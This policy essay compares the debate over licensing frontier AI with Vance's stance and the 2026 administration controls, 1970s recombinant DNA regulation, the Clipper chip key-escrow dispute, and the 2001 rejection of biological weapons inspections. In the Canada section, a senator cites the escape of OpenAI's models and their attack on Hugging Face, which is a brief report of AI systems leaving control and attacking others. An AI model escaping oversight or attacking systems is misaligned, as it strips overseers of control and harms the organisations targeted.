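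It is odd that the president signed a list of precautions against rogue and weapon-making AI two weeks after calling such dangers a hoax. He may have changed his mind, or he may have wanted to calm the public without passing a law. The third layer resembles Amodei's first step, outside evaluators, though an auditor hired by a company may have much less access than an evaluator who works inside it.

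### Discretion and published rules

Someone who opposes licensing because officials can't be trusted to judge AI models should also have opposed the June controls. Both let officials decide whether a company may release its product, and they differ mainly in the limits on the officials' discretion.

| | Amodei's proposed law | The June controls | The White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials keep a model off the market? | Yes, if it poses unacceptable risks in four named areas | Yes, and they did | No |
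| Can companies read the criteria in advance? | Yes, in the law and its rules | The administration has not released its testing framework | In outline, with minimum standards to follow |
| Is there protection against favouritism? | Amodei asks for safeguards | None specific to AI | Not needed for a voluntary promise |
| How does it end? | Congress changes the law | Officials lift the controls | A company stops keeping its promise |

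The administration's actions fit a preference for deciding case by case better than a general distrust of regulation. It used strong powers when a model alarmed it, but avoided published rules that would have bound officials as well as companies.

Another possible explanation is that the administration is too divided to have a settled preference. Earlier in 2026 it had tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company refused to let the Pentagon put its models to "all lawful use". Platformer describes one group of officials phasing Anthropic's models out of the government while another was expanding access to them.

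The administration could fairly defend its informal methods as faster than legislation. Mythos Preview appeared in April, and the government had an executive order and export controls in place by mid-June. Congress had passed no comparable law since Altman asked for one in 2023. Informal measures are also easier to undo, which anyone who fears locking in a mistake, as Dean Ball does, has good reason to value. The Commerce Department lifted the controls in less than three weeks, while a badly written statute might last for decades.

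But the same flexibility makes abuse easier. Critics of the pre-release review plans feared that officials would block models they considered "woke", or demand favours in return for approval. When Commerce stopped Anthropic's models, the government was already in a dispute with the company over its Pentagon contract. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials were responding to the models' abilities or punishing the company. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 is some evidence that the government did not single out Anthropic. Published criteria would let outsiders check whether officials treat similar models alike.

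Congress could also combine emergency powers with a statute that let officials stop a release at once, required them to give their reasons within 30 days, and made the order expire unless they justified extending it. That would keep most of the speed and make favouritism harder to hide. Vance told reporters that he wanted rules that would stick. Reversible measures don't, so he has reason to like this arrangement.

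### Vance and the 2028 election

Vance is widely expected to run for president in 2028, which gives him another reason to sound worried about AI without supporting a law. In *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, Galbraith (2026) calls his position a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism. Vance can appeal to the many voters who fear AI by criticising the companies that make it, but supporting the regulation those companies request would put him in conflict with the president and with donors who oppose new rules.

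Later reporting supports part of this interpretation. Isenstadt (2026), in *How Vance will play his cards in the run-up to 2028*, writes that Vance differs from Trump more in tone than in policy, and that people close to Vance expect him to avoid stressing his disagreements with Trump. Senator Ted Cruz, a possible rival, has attacked "nanny-state" Republicans, so a Republican who supported an AI licensing law could face trouble in a primary.

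There are also reasons for doubt. In 2024 and 2025, long before AI became a prominent election issue, Vance was already suspicious of companies that ask for regulation. If he simply wanted to please the public, he could support independent safety standards, which a large majority favoured in Quinnipiac's September poll. The platform he began to set out after the Republicans' losses in the November midterms focuses on problems such as health care and wealth inequality, according to Political Wire's *JD Vance Embraces Economic Populism* (2026). AI may therefore be a smaller part of his plans than Galbraith suggests.

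The vice president's public statements are not enough to establish what he privately believes. He would probably say much the same things in public whether he thought AI might cause a catastrophe or thought Amodei's fears were silly. He had reason to speak cautiously while the president was calling the danger a hoax, and reason to speak politely about Amodei's fears because so many voters share them. Private messages, or testimony from people who were in the room when officials discussed the June controls, would be better evidence.

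### The five tests applied to Vance

The five tests can still show how well his public position holds together.

There is little evidence that Vance has made personal sacrifices to act on the danger of AI. On the day Trump called the danger a hoax, Vance took a small political risk by telling reporters that the administration was concerned about AI. The June controls were a greater sacrifice for an administration that wanted to beat China, but Vance's part in that decision is unknown.

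Vance offers an alternative that is workable against hacking, but he has not said how companies should share defensive tools without also arming attackers, or what he would do about loss of control. In June, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) had already found it unclear how his views would become policy.

Vance does worse at applying his distrust consistently. He was suspicious of AI companies that asked for binding rules, yet the administration he serves accepted the same companies' promises to police themselves. If companies can use regulation to advance hidden interests, they can also use a voluntary accord to avoid a stricter law. Vance also seems to trust some technology executives more than others. According to Isenstadt, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to the whole industry, told Congress that Vance had personally urged Nvidia's board to reinstate him after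 a scandal. That did not concern AI regulation and proves nothing about Vance's motives, but it is a reason to ask whether his suspicion of lobbying extends to companies that oppose a slowdown.

Vance has not named any accident or test result that would lead him to support stronger rules. His answer to Douthat suggests one condition, a Chinese pause that America could verify, which resembles the condition Amodei later set for his own support. Vance has not said whether he would accept a pause on those terms.

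The last test, support for a revised remedy, has not happened yet. If Congress turned the Accord's four layers into law, with published standards and penalties but no international body, the bill would contain nothing like the "one-world governance structure" that Vance rejected. It would also meet his request for rules that Congress and the White House could agree on, if Trump would sign it. Vance could still object to the penalties or the cost, but he would need a different reason from the one he gave on *All-In*.

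## Genetic engineering: scientists against legislation in the 1970s

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists around the world to stop certain experiments in genetic engineering, including experiments of their own. Three years later some of the eleven, with hundreds of colleagues, were fighting bills to regulate the work. Congress never passed one, and the epidemics the biologists had feared did not occur. Unlike the disputes over AI, this one is old enough for people to compare the objectors' predictions with what happened.

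### The alarm

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists learned to use an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, which attach to any DNA cut by the same enzyme. They could splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copied the gene whenever it divided. They usually used *Escherichia coli*, or *E. coli*, a species that lives in human intestines.

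The use of *E. coli* as a host alarmed some scientists. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the bacterium. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object to using "a bug that grows in your gut". If the altered bacterium escaped, it might spread a cause of cancer from person to person. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment.

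In the 1974 appeal, a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Berg asked scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. The first gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses. According to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), many scientists disliked the moratorium, but all of them observed it.

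In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume genetic engineering experiments. They agreed to match the safeguards to how hazardous they guessed each experiment to be. Some safeguards were physical, such as sealed laboratories, and others were biological, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

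On the third evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists about liability and suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over their research. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves. The next day only four or five people voted against the final statement. One was James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the 1974 appeal. So two years before Congress considered any rules, the scientists wanted to keep outsiders from writing them.

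### Whom the guidelines bound

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar agreement into detailed guidelines that prohibited some experiments and set containment levels for the rest. When NIH (1976) announced them on 23 June, it said they would apply to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors, and that it expected other laboratories to adopt them.

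Other federal agencies soon required the same of the researchers they funded. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that private companies remained free to ignore the guidelines, although most chose to comply. The guidelines were therefore only a voluntary commitment for drug companies, but for university scientists who lived on federal grants they were much stronger than the promises AI companies have made to governments.

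### The bills and the Cambridge ordinance

A committee of federal agencies concluded in 1977 that only a statute could extend the guidelines to everyone. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson, who was the director of NIH in 1977, counts 12 bills introduced in the two-year session of Congress that began that January. Senator Edward Kennedy introduced the Carter administration's bill on 1 April and then revised it radically. Representative Paul Rogers sponsored the main bill in the House.

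Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already imposed a moratorium after its mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned in 1976 that Harvard planned a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments. "Something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein," he said, according to Time's *Doomsday*. The city appointed a board of residents, among them a nurse, a social worker and an engineer, to study the danger. The board heard 75 hours of testimony and concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's, as The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* recounts.

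The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, including private ones. It also banned the most hazardous class of experiments and required institutions to try to check whether the bacteria survived in their workers' intestines.

| | Kennedy's Senate bill | Rogers's House bill | Cambridge ordinance |
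|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | A new commission of 11, including six people who had never worked in biological research | The Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, with an advisory committee of 17 | The city's health commissioner, with a biohazards committee |
| Licences | Yes | Yes | No, but the committee reviews every proposal |
| Stricter local rules | Allowed | Only with the Secretary's approval, in the 1978 version | It is one |
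| Penalty | Up to $10,000 a day for each violation, and loss of the licence | Fines | $200 a day, and possible closure |

### Why scientists objected

Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, gave two reasons against legislation in an annual report, reprinted in part in *Philip Handler on recombinant DNA research* (1977). He feared that a law letting officials decide what scientists may investigate would make further steps of that kind easier. He also thought the hazards existed "largely in the imaginations of a very small group of scientists". He argued that new disease-causing microbes are extremely rare in nature, even though microbes constantly exchange genes.

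Harlyn Halvorson, a biologist who spoke for a coalition of scientific societies, objected mainly to Kennedy's commission. In *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* (Fields), he calls the commission expensive and unnecessary and complains that the bill would give lay people too much authority. But his coalition published principles for a law it could accept. Under these principles, the existing health department would be in charge and could change the standards as needed, and researchers would have substantial representation on the local committees that approved experiments. He judged that the House bill met most of them.

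Many scientists feared city councils more than they feared Congress. Maxine Singer, who had helped raise the alarm in 1973, warned a colleague that multiple local regulations would cause confusion (Singer, 1977). Handler thought a federal law was inevitable and perhaps even desirable, and he wanted it to override local laws. OpenAI made much the same complaint about a "patchwork of state laws" in 2024.

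The opponents of the Senate bill held different positions. Handler had largely stopped believing in the danger, and Halvorson wanted a different law. Fredrickson is a better example of someone who took the danger seriously but opposed a statute. He called uncertainty about risk "a compelling reason for caution" and hoped nobody would revive the bills. He also had an institutional interest, because without a law his own agency kept control.

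### The campaign

A total of 277 participants in two scientific conferences signed protests against the proposed legislation in the summer of 1977. Sullivan, the science editor of *The New York Times*, reports in *Legislating the Laboratories* that one protest said "no indication of actual danger has been uncovered". Some opponents compared the bills to the Soviet government's suppression of genetics under Stalin. Sullivan found the parallel questionable, because Congress was trying to decide what was safe rather than what was true.

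Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) reports that Norton Zinder, another signer of the 1974 appeal, lobbied against a restrictive bill that the New York legislature had passed, and that the governor vetoed it.

Universities also lobbied. Harvard and two others formed a group called Friends of DNA, which sent a newsletter to about 75 universities and hired a representative in Washington. Chira reports in *Red Tape and DNA* that Harvard withdrew its support from Rogers's bill after an amendment weakened the clause that overrode local rules. The chairman of the full House committee then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Congressional staff found errors in it, and Rogers wrote another version that restored the clause. Harvard was willing to support some regulation, but it had remarkable access for an institution that the law would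 regulate.

### The new evidence on *E. coli*

Most experiments used a strain called K-12, which laboratories had kept since the 1920s. In June 1977 about 50 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what they knew about it. Some described tests in which volunteers had swallowed the bacteria, and the results suggested that the strain could not establish itself outside the laboratory. Sherwood Gorbach, a medical scientist at Tufts University, wrote to Fredrickson that the participants agreed unanimously that inserting DNA could not turn K-12 into a cause of epidemics.

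Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama was an especially persuasive witness. In 1974 he had circulated a 16-page memorandum asking for tighter restrictions than Berg's committee proposed, and promised to stop some of his own experiments. He later reported producing a version of K-12 that could multiply only under special laboratory conditions. By the time he wrote his June letter about the bills, Curtiss (1977) considered experiments with K-12 harmless.

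The timing looks a little like solution aversion. In February 1977 NIH read parts of the proposed bills, including the heavy penalties, to leading scientists. Fredrickson says their last traces of indifference were gone within two weeks. The Falmouth meeting came four months later. But two British scientists had already presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other intestinal bacteria, and NIH's advisers began revising the guidelines in January 1977, before anyone introduced the first of the 12 bills. The threat of a law may explain why so many people signed protests that summer, but not the results of the tests on volunteers.

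Some of the claims went beyond the evidence they were based on. About a fifth of experiments used other hosts, and experts still disagreed about viruses. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, complained in 1978 that NIH was relaxing its rules without a programme to measure the risks. His complaint had some merit, because NIH did not propose a plan for such a programme until April 1979, three months after the relaxed rules took effect. However, NIH had arranged one risk experiment earlier, and opponents of the research had sued unsuccessfully to block it.

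### No statute, and looser guidelines

Kennedy put off action on his bill in September 1977. Committees in both houses approved bills, but neither house ever debated one on the floor. Xconomy attributes the failure partly to animosity between the chairmen of the House committee and the subcommittee shaping the bill, so the scientists' campaign does not deserve all the credit or blame. In 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson III proposed a far lighter law, which would have required laboratories outside the guidelines only to notify the government of their work, but Congress did not act on it.

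NIH meanwhile relaxed its rules in stages. The version that took effect in January 1979 exempted many experiments, and by July 1981 NIH had exempted nearly all work with K-12. Two scientists, one of them an organiser of Asilomar, proposed making the guidelines entirely voluntary. In 1982 NIH's advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained mandatory at institutions with NIH funding.

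A statute might have been harder to loosen than the guidelines were. Berg and Singer credit the guidelines with starting strict and relaxing as knowledge grew, and contrast them with rules that stay in place after a risk has proved minimal. But the guidelines changed more slowly than this account suggests. They had no procedure for revision at first, and Fredrickson describes them as practically frozen for two and a half years.

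### A small danger and an untested alternative

Unlike most opponents of a law, the objectors had an alternative that was already in force. The outcome also supported their position, since the danger proved much smaller than they had once feared. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that researchers had done millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health.

The second does not show that the alternative was a good one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone thought the guidelines were equally likely to be strong or weak. If the bacteria had been dangerous, strong guidelines might have had a 90% chance of preventing any accident for twenty years, and weak ones a 30% chance. Twenty safe years would then raise the probability that the guidelines were strong from 50% to 75%. But if the bacteria were harmless, twenty safe years were certain either way, so the probability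 would stay at 50%. Fredrickson made a similar point about Asilomar, writing that people should judge it without mentioning that none of the hazards appeared.

Scientists' record of following the guidelines is better evidence, and it is mixed. The whole field had observed the moratorium. But in 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the insulin gene in a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and started again, and NIH found out only when a journalist called. At Harvard, an inquiry prompted by a citizen's complaint found that the biologist Charles Thomas had essentially followed the guidelines but lacked NIH's approval for his experiments.

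Nobody was hurt in either case. But if the organism had been dangerous, a regulator that depends on journalists and neighbours to report violations might have learned of one too late. The feeble bacteria would have offered some protection even when people broke the rules, which is a good argument for that part of the guidelines. A larger gap was that the guidelines did not bind companies. A statute could have bound them, and Cambridge's ordinance did so within that city.

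### Were they protecting their autonomy?

Critics thought the scientists were defending their independence and their careers. In *Dealing With Experts*, an article in the radical magazine *Science for the People*, Park and Thacher (1977) point out that most members of the panel that wrote the guidelines were already using the technique or planning to. They quote one adviser, Sidney Udenfriend, who feared that if non-scientists could question this research, "we'll open ourselves up to all kinds of things". Curtiss himself had warned NIH that researchers might appear to have vested interests, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

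Fredrickson, who was not hostile to the scientists, agreed that their belief in regulating themselves became the central theme of the controversy. That belief also helps to explain why Halvorson's coalition wanted the health department in charge. NIH belonged to that department and paid for much of the research. The Senate committee cited this conflict of interest as a reason to create a separate commission.

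Scientists had reasons beyond self-interest to want autonomy, since a commission that misunderstood the science might have blocked useful work without improving safety. But their fear of lay people was exaggerated. The Cambridge residents listened to both sides and let the research continue. The city's moratorium did delay work at Harvard, and members of one laboratory said that researchers in California had made a discovery their own lab could have pursued. The ordinance that followed was much less burdensome.

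The scientists had also given up experiments before anyone forced them to, which suggests they cared about more than their freedom. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that Watson came to regret supporting the moratorium and campaigned for years against any legislation. When a television interviewer asked Berg in March 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, Distillations reports, he answered that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do", but that he didn't know what he would say if he had to do it again. Responding to an early warning with a heavy law could make the next group of scientists slower to give one.

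## Encryption: the Clipper chip and government access to keys

Congress never created Kennedy's commission, so nobody could test the claim that it would mishandle genetic engineering. In the 1990s the American government built another disputed remedy into a microchip, the Clipper chip, and a researcher who doubted the remedy obtained samples of the chip and tested them.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* of April 1993 acknowledged that encryption protects business secrets and private conversations, but warned that "terrorists, drug dealers, and other criminals" could use it too. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) reports that an FBI unit had predicted in 1992 that within three years the police would understand at most 40% of the calls they wiretapped,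 and possibly none.

Those fifteen computer scientists and security experts became the best-known opponents of government access, but they wrote that they took "no issue" with the police's wish to carry out lawful surveillance. One of them, Matt Blaze, had earlier looked back on the dispute in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), writing that "fortunately" the worst fears of the police had not come true. So these opponents accepted that criminals could hide behind encryption, though they thought officials had exaggerated how much this would hamper the police. The danger was also smaller than in the AI debate, since nobody expected encrypted phone calls to end civilisation.

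### How key escrow would have worked

The administration wanted to give everyone strong encryption while keeping a spare key for the police. Under this arrangement, key escrow, someone other than the user holds a copy of the key or the means to recover it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, designed the Clipper chip to do this for telephone calls:

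1. The manufacturer gives each chip a serial number and a permanent "unit key". Two separate agencies each store half of the unit key, and neither half is any use alone.
2. When two people with Clipper devices start a call, the devices agree on a "session key" for that call only. The chips use it to scramble the conversation.
3. Each chip also sends a "Law Enforcement Access Field". This holds the chip's serial number and a copy of the session key, which only the unit key can unlock. The other chip won't unscramble anything until it has received a valid field.
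4. Police with a court order record the call and the field. They open the field with a "family key" common to all the chips and read the serial number.
5. They take the serial number and proof of their legal authority to the two agencies, and each agency hands over its half of the unit key.
6. The police combine the halves, unlock the session key and listen to the call.

A thief who broke into only one agency would get nothing useful. But a chip's unit key never changed, so someone with both halves of it and the family key could in principle decrypt every call they had recorded from that device.

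The scheme was voluntary, but the government encouraged companies to adopt it. American law treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it, and the administration offered better export prospects for Clipper products. AT&T had already announced a telephone encryption device with no spare key. According to Blaze, the government persuaded the company to switch to Clipper and promised to buy a significant number of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each.

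The White House said it was not banning other encryption, but it declined to say that Americans had a right to an "unbreakable commercial encryption product". The New York Times (1994) reported that some executives feared a voluntary standard would be the first step towards a compulsory one. Other critics asked how the agencies would protect the keys they held, and why a criminal would buy a telephone that the government had said it could unscramble.

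### What Blaze found

Blaze was then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. Most criticism of Clipper concerned politics or the chip's classified cipher, so he chose a question he could answer by experiment. He asked whether someone could use the chip's strong encryption without giving the police a working access field. The NSA supplied samples of a newer device with the same escrow system and agreed to let him publish his results.

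In 1994 Matt Blaze found that the Clipper chip's check on its law enforcement access field was too weak. A user could send a false field that the other chip would accept but the police could not use. Two people could then talk using the government's own cipher without the government being able to listen.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency responsible for the standard, replied on 2 June to Blaze's draft, which was dated 20 May. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* conceded that a user willing to take "substantial time and trouble" could defeat the feature, and said that government researchers had known this. It pointed out that Blaze's method was too slow for ordinary telephone calls, and added that anyone who wanted to evade the police would probably choose something simpler, such as a device without escrow or a second layer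 of encryption.

That last point is an odd defence of a scheme aimed at criminals, because the critics had made the same point from the beginning. It still has some value, because many criminals are careless and some would have used whatever telephone the shop sold them.

NIST had a stronger case when it said that the flaw did not expose anyone's conversations to eavesdroppers, since Blaze had written the same thing himself. His finding was therefore evidence that Clipper would not work, but not that it would make honest people less safe.

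Blaze thinks the flaw he found may have hastened Clipper's end, but that key escrow would have failed anyway. Software was making encryption almost free, while Clipper required a special chip, and the growing store of keys would have attracted thieves. The government tried several revised schemes called "key recovery". It gave up in 2000 because of pressure from industry and resistance from the European Union, according to Abelson and colleagues, and relaxed the export rules.

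### From one flaw to every design

The flaw Blaze found in Clipper did not show that every system of government access must fail, because engineers could have fixed it with a stronger check. *Keys Under Doormats* made a separate, general argument against such systems after the FBI's director, James Comey, and the British prime minister, David Cameron, revived the demand for access.

Abelson and colleagues argue that any such system would have to keep a means of unlocking messages for as long as the police might want to read them. Many modern services instead use forward secrecy, creating a new key for each exchange and then deleting it, so a thief who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. If an escrow key could still unlock those messages, a thief who stole it could read them. Abelson and colleagues conclude that "all known methods" of third-party escrow are incompatible with forward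 secrecy.

Government access would also make software more complicated, and complicated software has more mistakes. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to add the feature. Testing it would be hard because the police would normally use it in secret.

Finally, whoever held the keys would become a target. Suppose each keyholder has a 1% chance per year (an invented figure) of losing control of a key that unlocks everything. If the failures are independent, the yearly chance that at least one keyholder loses control is about 10% with ten keyholders and 63% with a hundred. Splitting a key between two agencies, as Clipper did, would cut that key's yearly risk to 0.01%. But Abelson and colleagues say that the police want access so quickly that splitting keys or storing them offline would be impractical. A government could partly answer this objection by accepting slower access.

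"Keys Under Doormats" also gave examples of access systems that had gone wrong. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people used the lawful wiretapping feature in a Vodafone telephone switch to eavesdrop on 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. Insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006. The NSA found security problems in every switch that manufacturers submitted to it as compliant with wiretapping rules.

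This is good evidence that access adds risk, but it doesn't prove that a safe enough system is impossible. The paper notes that many companies keep spare keys to their employees' laptops. It argues that the difficulty lies in doing this for the whole world, with thousands of police forces and governments that don't trust one another. Its conclusion is a judgement about engineering and institutions, and a working design could overturn it.

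### Salt Typhoon

In 2024, US authorities discovered that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into the country's telephone networks. The group, which security researchers call Salt Typhoon, breached at least nine providers, including Verizon and AT&T, and targeted the phones of leading politicians, among them Donald Trump (Gallagher, 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*).

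That November the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, announced that the hackers had stolen call records and copied "certain information that was subject to U.S. law enforcement requests" under court orders. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, said the targets included the systems that telephone companies use for court-ordered surveillance. Federal officials then recommended that Americans use encrypted communications.

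The intrusion supports the warning about concentrated targets, because a foreign intelligence service would want to know whom the FBI is watching. It is weaker evidence that the wiretapping rules caused the breach. The hackers may have entered the networks some other way and then found the surveillance systems. Gallagher describes a 2022 report to CISA that already warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in the networks, and those would have existed without any wiretaps. Also, Salt Typhoon attacked telephone companies' systems, not a store of encryption keys.

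The problem extended beyond one country and one year. In August 2025, CISA (2025) and its foreign partners jointly warned about Chinese state-sponsored hackers whose activity overlapped with Salt Typhoon's, based on investigations in several countries that ran until July 2025.

### Why the objection was strong

Blaze identified one part of the device and described how it would fail. The device's builders could repeat his experiment, so nobody had to trust his opinion of the government. NIST could dispute how much the flaw mattered, but not that it existed. Most predictions about AI laws are much harder to check, because nobody can test a licensing agency in a laboratory.

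He had relevant expertise. Bias is an unlikely explanation for his finding, since it publicly embarrassed his own employer, AT&T, the only company that ever made a full product based on Clipper. However, another expert, the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, supported Clipper and explained its safeguards in a technical summary (Denning (1993), in *The Clipper Chip*).

Abelson and colleagues defended a broader claim, but they too made it possible to prove them wrong. They asked officials for concrete technical requirements that outsiders could examine, and said that legislators should reject any plan without them. Most opponents of AI regulation have not explained as well what would change their minds.

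They also applied the objection to every government, asking whether a British developer who had to give Britain access would have to give it to China as well. Required access weakens encryption whichever government demands it, so nobody could dismiss the argument as hostility to one president or party. Technology companies had a commercial interest in agreeing, since they wanted to sell encryption abroad, but that had no bearing on whether the encryption was secure.

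### The police reply

Knowing how encryption fails doesn't tell anyone how many crimes go unsolved because the police can't break it. After the tribunal ruling on Apple in November 2026, a British government spokesperson said that terrorists, child abusers and organised criminals "cannot be allowed to operate beyond the reach of the law". The spokesperson argued that a judge can authorise the police to search a house, a parcel or a car, and that the online world should be no different. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, gives the statement in full.

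The critics reply that the police have adapted. Blaze cites the official American figures for 2010, when investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretap cases and the encryption never prevented them from getting the evidence. The FBI's forecast was wrong about those years. But the figures leave out wiretaps that investigators didn't attempt because they expected to learn nothing. The figures are also poor evidence about the present, because few people in 2010 used messaging apps with end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and recipient hold the keys.

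As an alternative, Blaze suggests that the police can usually find a readable copy of a message on someone's computer or phone, which lets them pursue a suspect without weakening everyone else's security. But breaking into a device takes skill and money that a small police force may not have, and it works only while the device has a flaw. *Keys Under Doormats* offers questions for officials to answer but no replacement for the access they would lose. Police officers can reasonably complain that critics offer them too little, though this doesn't make an unsafe design safer.

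Technical officials at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, have also challenged the claim that access would be futile. Martin recalls a 2018 essay in which they argued that criminals would not simply change services once they knew about an access scheme. If they are right, access would help the police more than the critics of Clipper expected. Judging a scheme would still require comparing that benefit with the harm from a rare but enormous breach, and neither side has good figures for both.

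### Britain and Canada in 2025 and 2026

Britain's dispute with Apple concerned Advanced Data Protection, a feature that keeps the keys to a user's online backups on the user's devices, so Apple can't read the backups. The government secretly ordered Apple to remain able to provide the data. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature for British users, which left law-abiding customers with less protection too.

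Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), in a judgment of Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, recount that Tulsi Gabbard, then the American director of national intelligence, announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. By October, they add, the *Financial Times* was reporting that Britain had issued a new order in September. Gabbard was defending Americans' data, a narrower complaint than that of the engineers, who object to such access for any government.

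On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice, which officials had refused to confirm for almost two years. It has not yet decided whether the notice was lawful, and it expects to hear that case in the first half of 2027. The secrecy has made this argument less productive than the one over Clipper, because outsiders can't look for flaws in a requirement they aren't allowed to read. In the Clipper case, the NSA let Blaze test its device and publish the result.

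Canada has debated its proposal in public. *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026) reports the government's position that the bill requires no backdoors and that companies may refuse any demand that would create a "systemic vulnerability". *Doubling Down on Metadata* (Geist, 2026) reports that a Senate committee tightened the definition of that term and added a requirement that orders be "necessary and proportionate", over the objections of police witnesses.

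In an October speech, *Bill C-22*, Senator Yuen Pau Woo said the government had not yet shown that the benefits to investigators justified the added security risks. He cited the escape of OpenAI's models and their attack on Hugging Face as new evidence. He later proposed an amendment to stop the government from using the bill's access powers to force a company to decrypt information or weaken any electronic protection. The Senate rejected the amendment by 49 votes to 13 and passed the bill by 58 to 6 on 3 December, sending it back to the House of Commons.

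Geist (2026), in *I Obviously Believe It Can*, complains that the bill's supporters called Woo's amendment both unnecessary and harmful to police access. If the bill already protected encryption completely, repeating the protection should have done no harm. The supporters may have a defence, because the amendment would also have covered data that a company can already decrypt with its own keys. An amendment that protected only messages for which the company holds no key would have avoided this problem, and the vote on it would have shown more clearly whether the government wanted access to those messages too.

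## Biological weapons: the American rejection of inspections in 2001

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected a draft treaty that would have sent international inspectors into laboratories and drug factories to look for signs of biological weapons. Donald Mahley, who led the American delegation in Geneva, said the threat from these weapons was "both real and growing". Unlike many of the biologists who fought regulation in the 1970s, he still believed in the danger. But he argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would put American secrets at risk (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, Washington File, 2001). He promised that Washington would develop other ideas, but twenty-five years later the world still has no system of inspections for biological weapons.

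### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which took effect in 1975, forbids its members to develop, make or keep germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the accused member may have a veto.

The Soviet Union, which had a veto in the UN Security Council, had helped to draft the convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no other government had the right to send inspectors. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

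Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, after losing the Gulf War. By then it had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin. United Nations inspectors, who had far greater powers than any treaty gives, visited its main plant, where Iraqi officials told them it made animal feed. The inspectors later found that Iraq had imported much more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to the weapons programme. Both sides in the later argument over inspections could cite this case, because an ordinary visit had missed the programme but years of persistent work exposed it.

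In the early 1990s a group of experts studied whether verification was feasible. The Arms Control Association recounts that they concluded available measures would strengthen the convention, and that a special conference accepted this. Negotiations on a protocol, or supplementary treaty, began in 1995. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote the negotiators' instructions, which called for measures that were reliable but also "as non-intrusive as possible", two aims that were hard to reconcile.

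### What the draft required

On 30 March 2001 the chairman of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, put forward a compromise text. It ran to 210 pages, according to the Arms Control Association, and relied on three measures:

1. **Declarations.** Each country would report its most relevant sites and activities, such as biodefence programmes and work with listed dangerous germs.
2. **Visits.** Inspectors would visit declared sites chosen at random. They could also visit to settle a question about a declaration if consultations had failed.
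3. **Investigations.** If one member accused another of cheating, inspectors could go to any site, declared or not. They could also investigate a suspicious outbreak of disease.

The draft would also have created an international organisation to run the system and help members with peaceful biology. The draft's supporters wanted any government considering cheating to be less sure of getting away with it, though they did not expect inspectors to find every hidden weapon.

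### Whether inspectors would have caught anyone

Mahley based much of his case on a comparison with chemical weapons, which have had their own inspectors since 1997. The main ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. Governments can list those plants, and an unlisted plant arouses suspicion. For now, frontier AI needs large stocks of chips, which gives inspectors a similar advantage.

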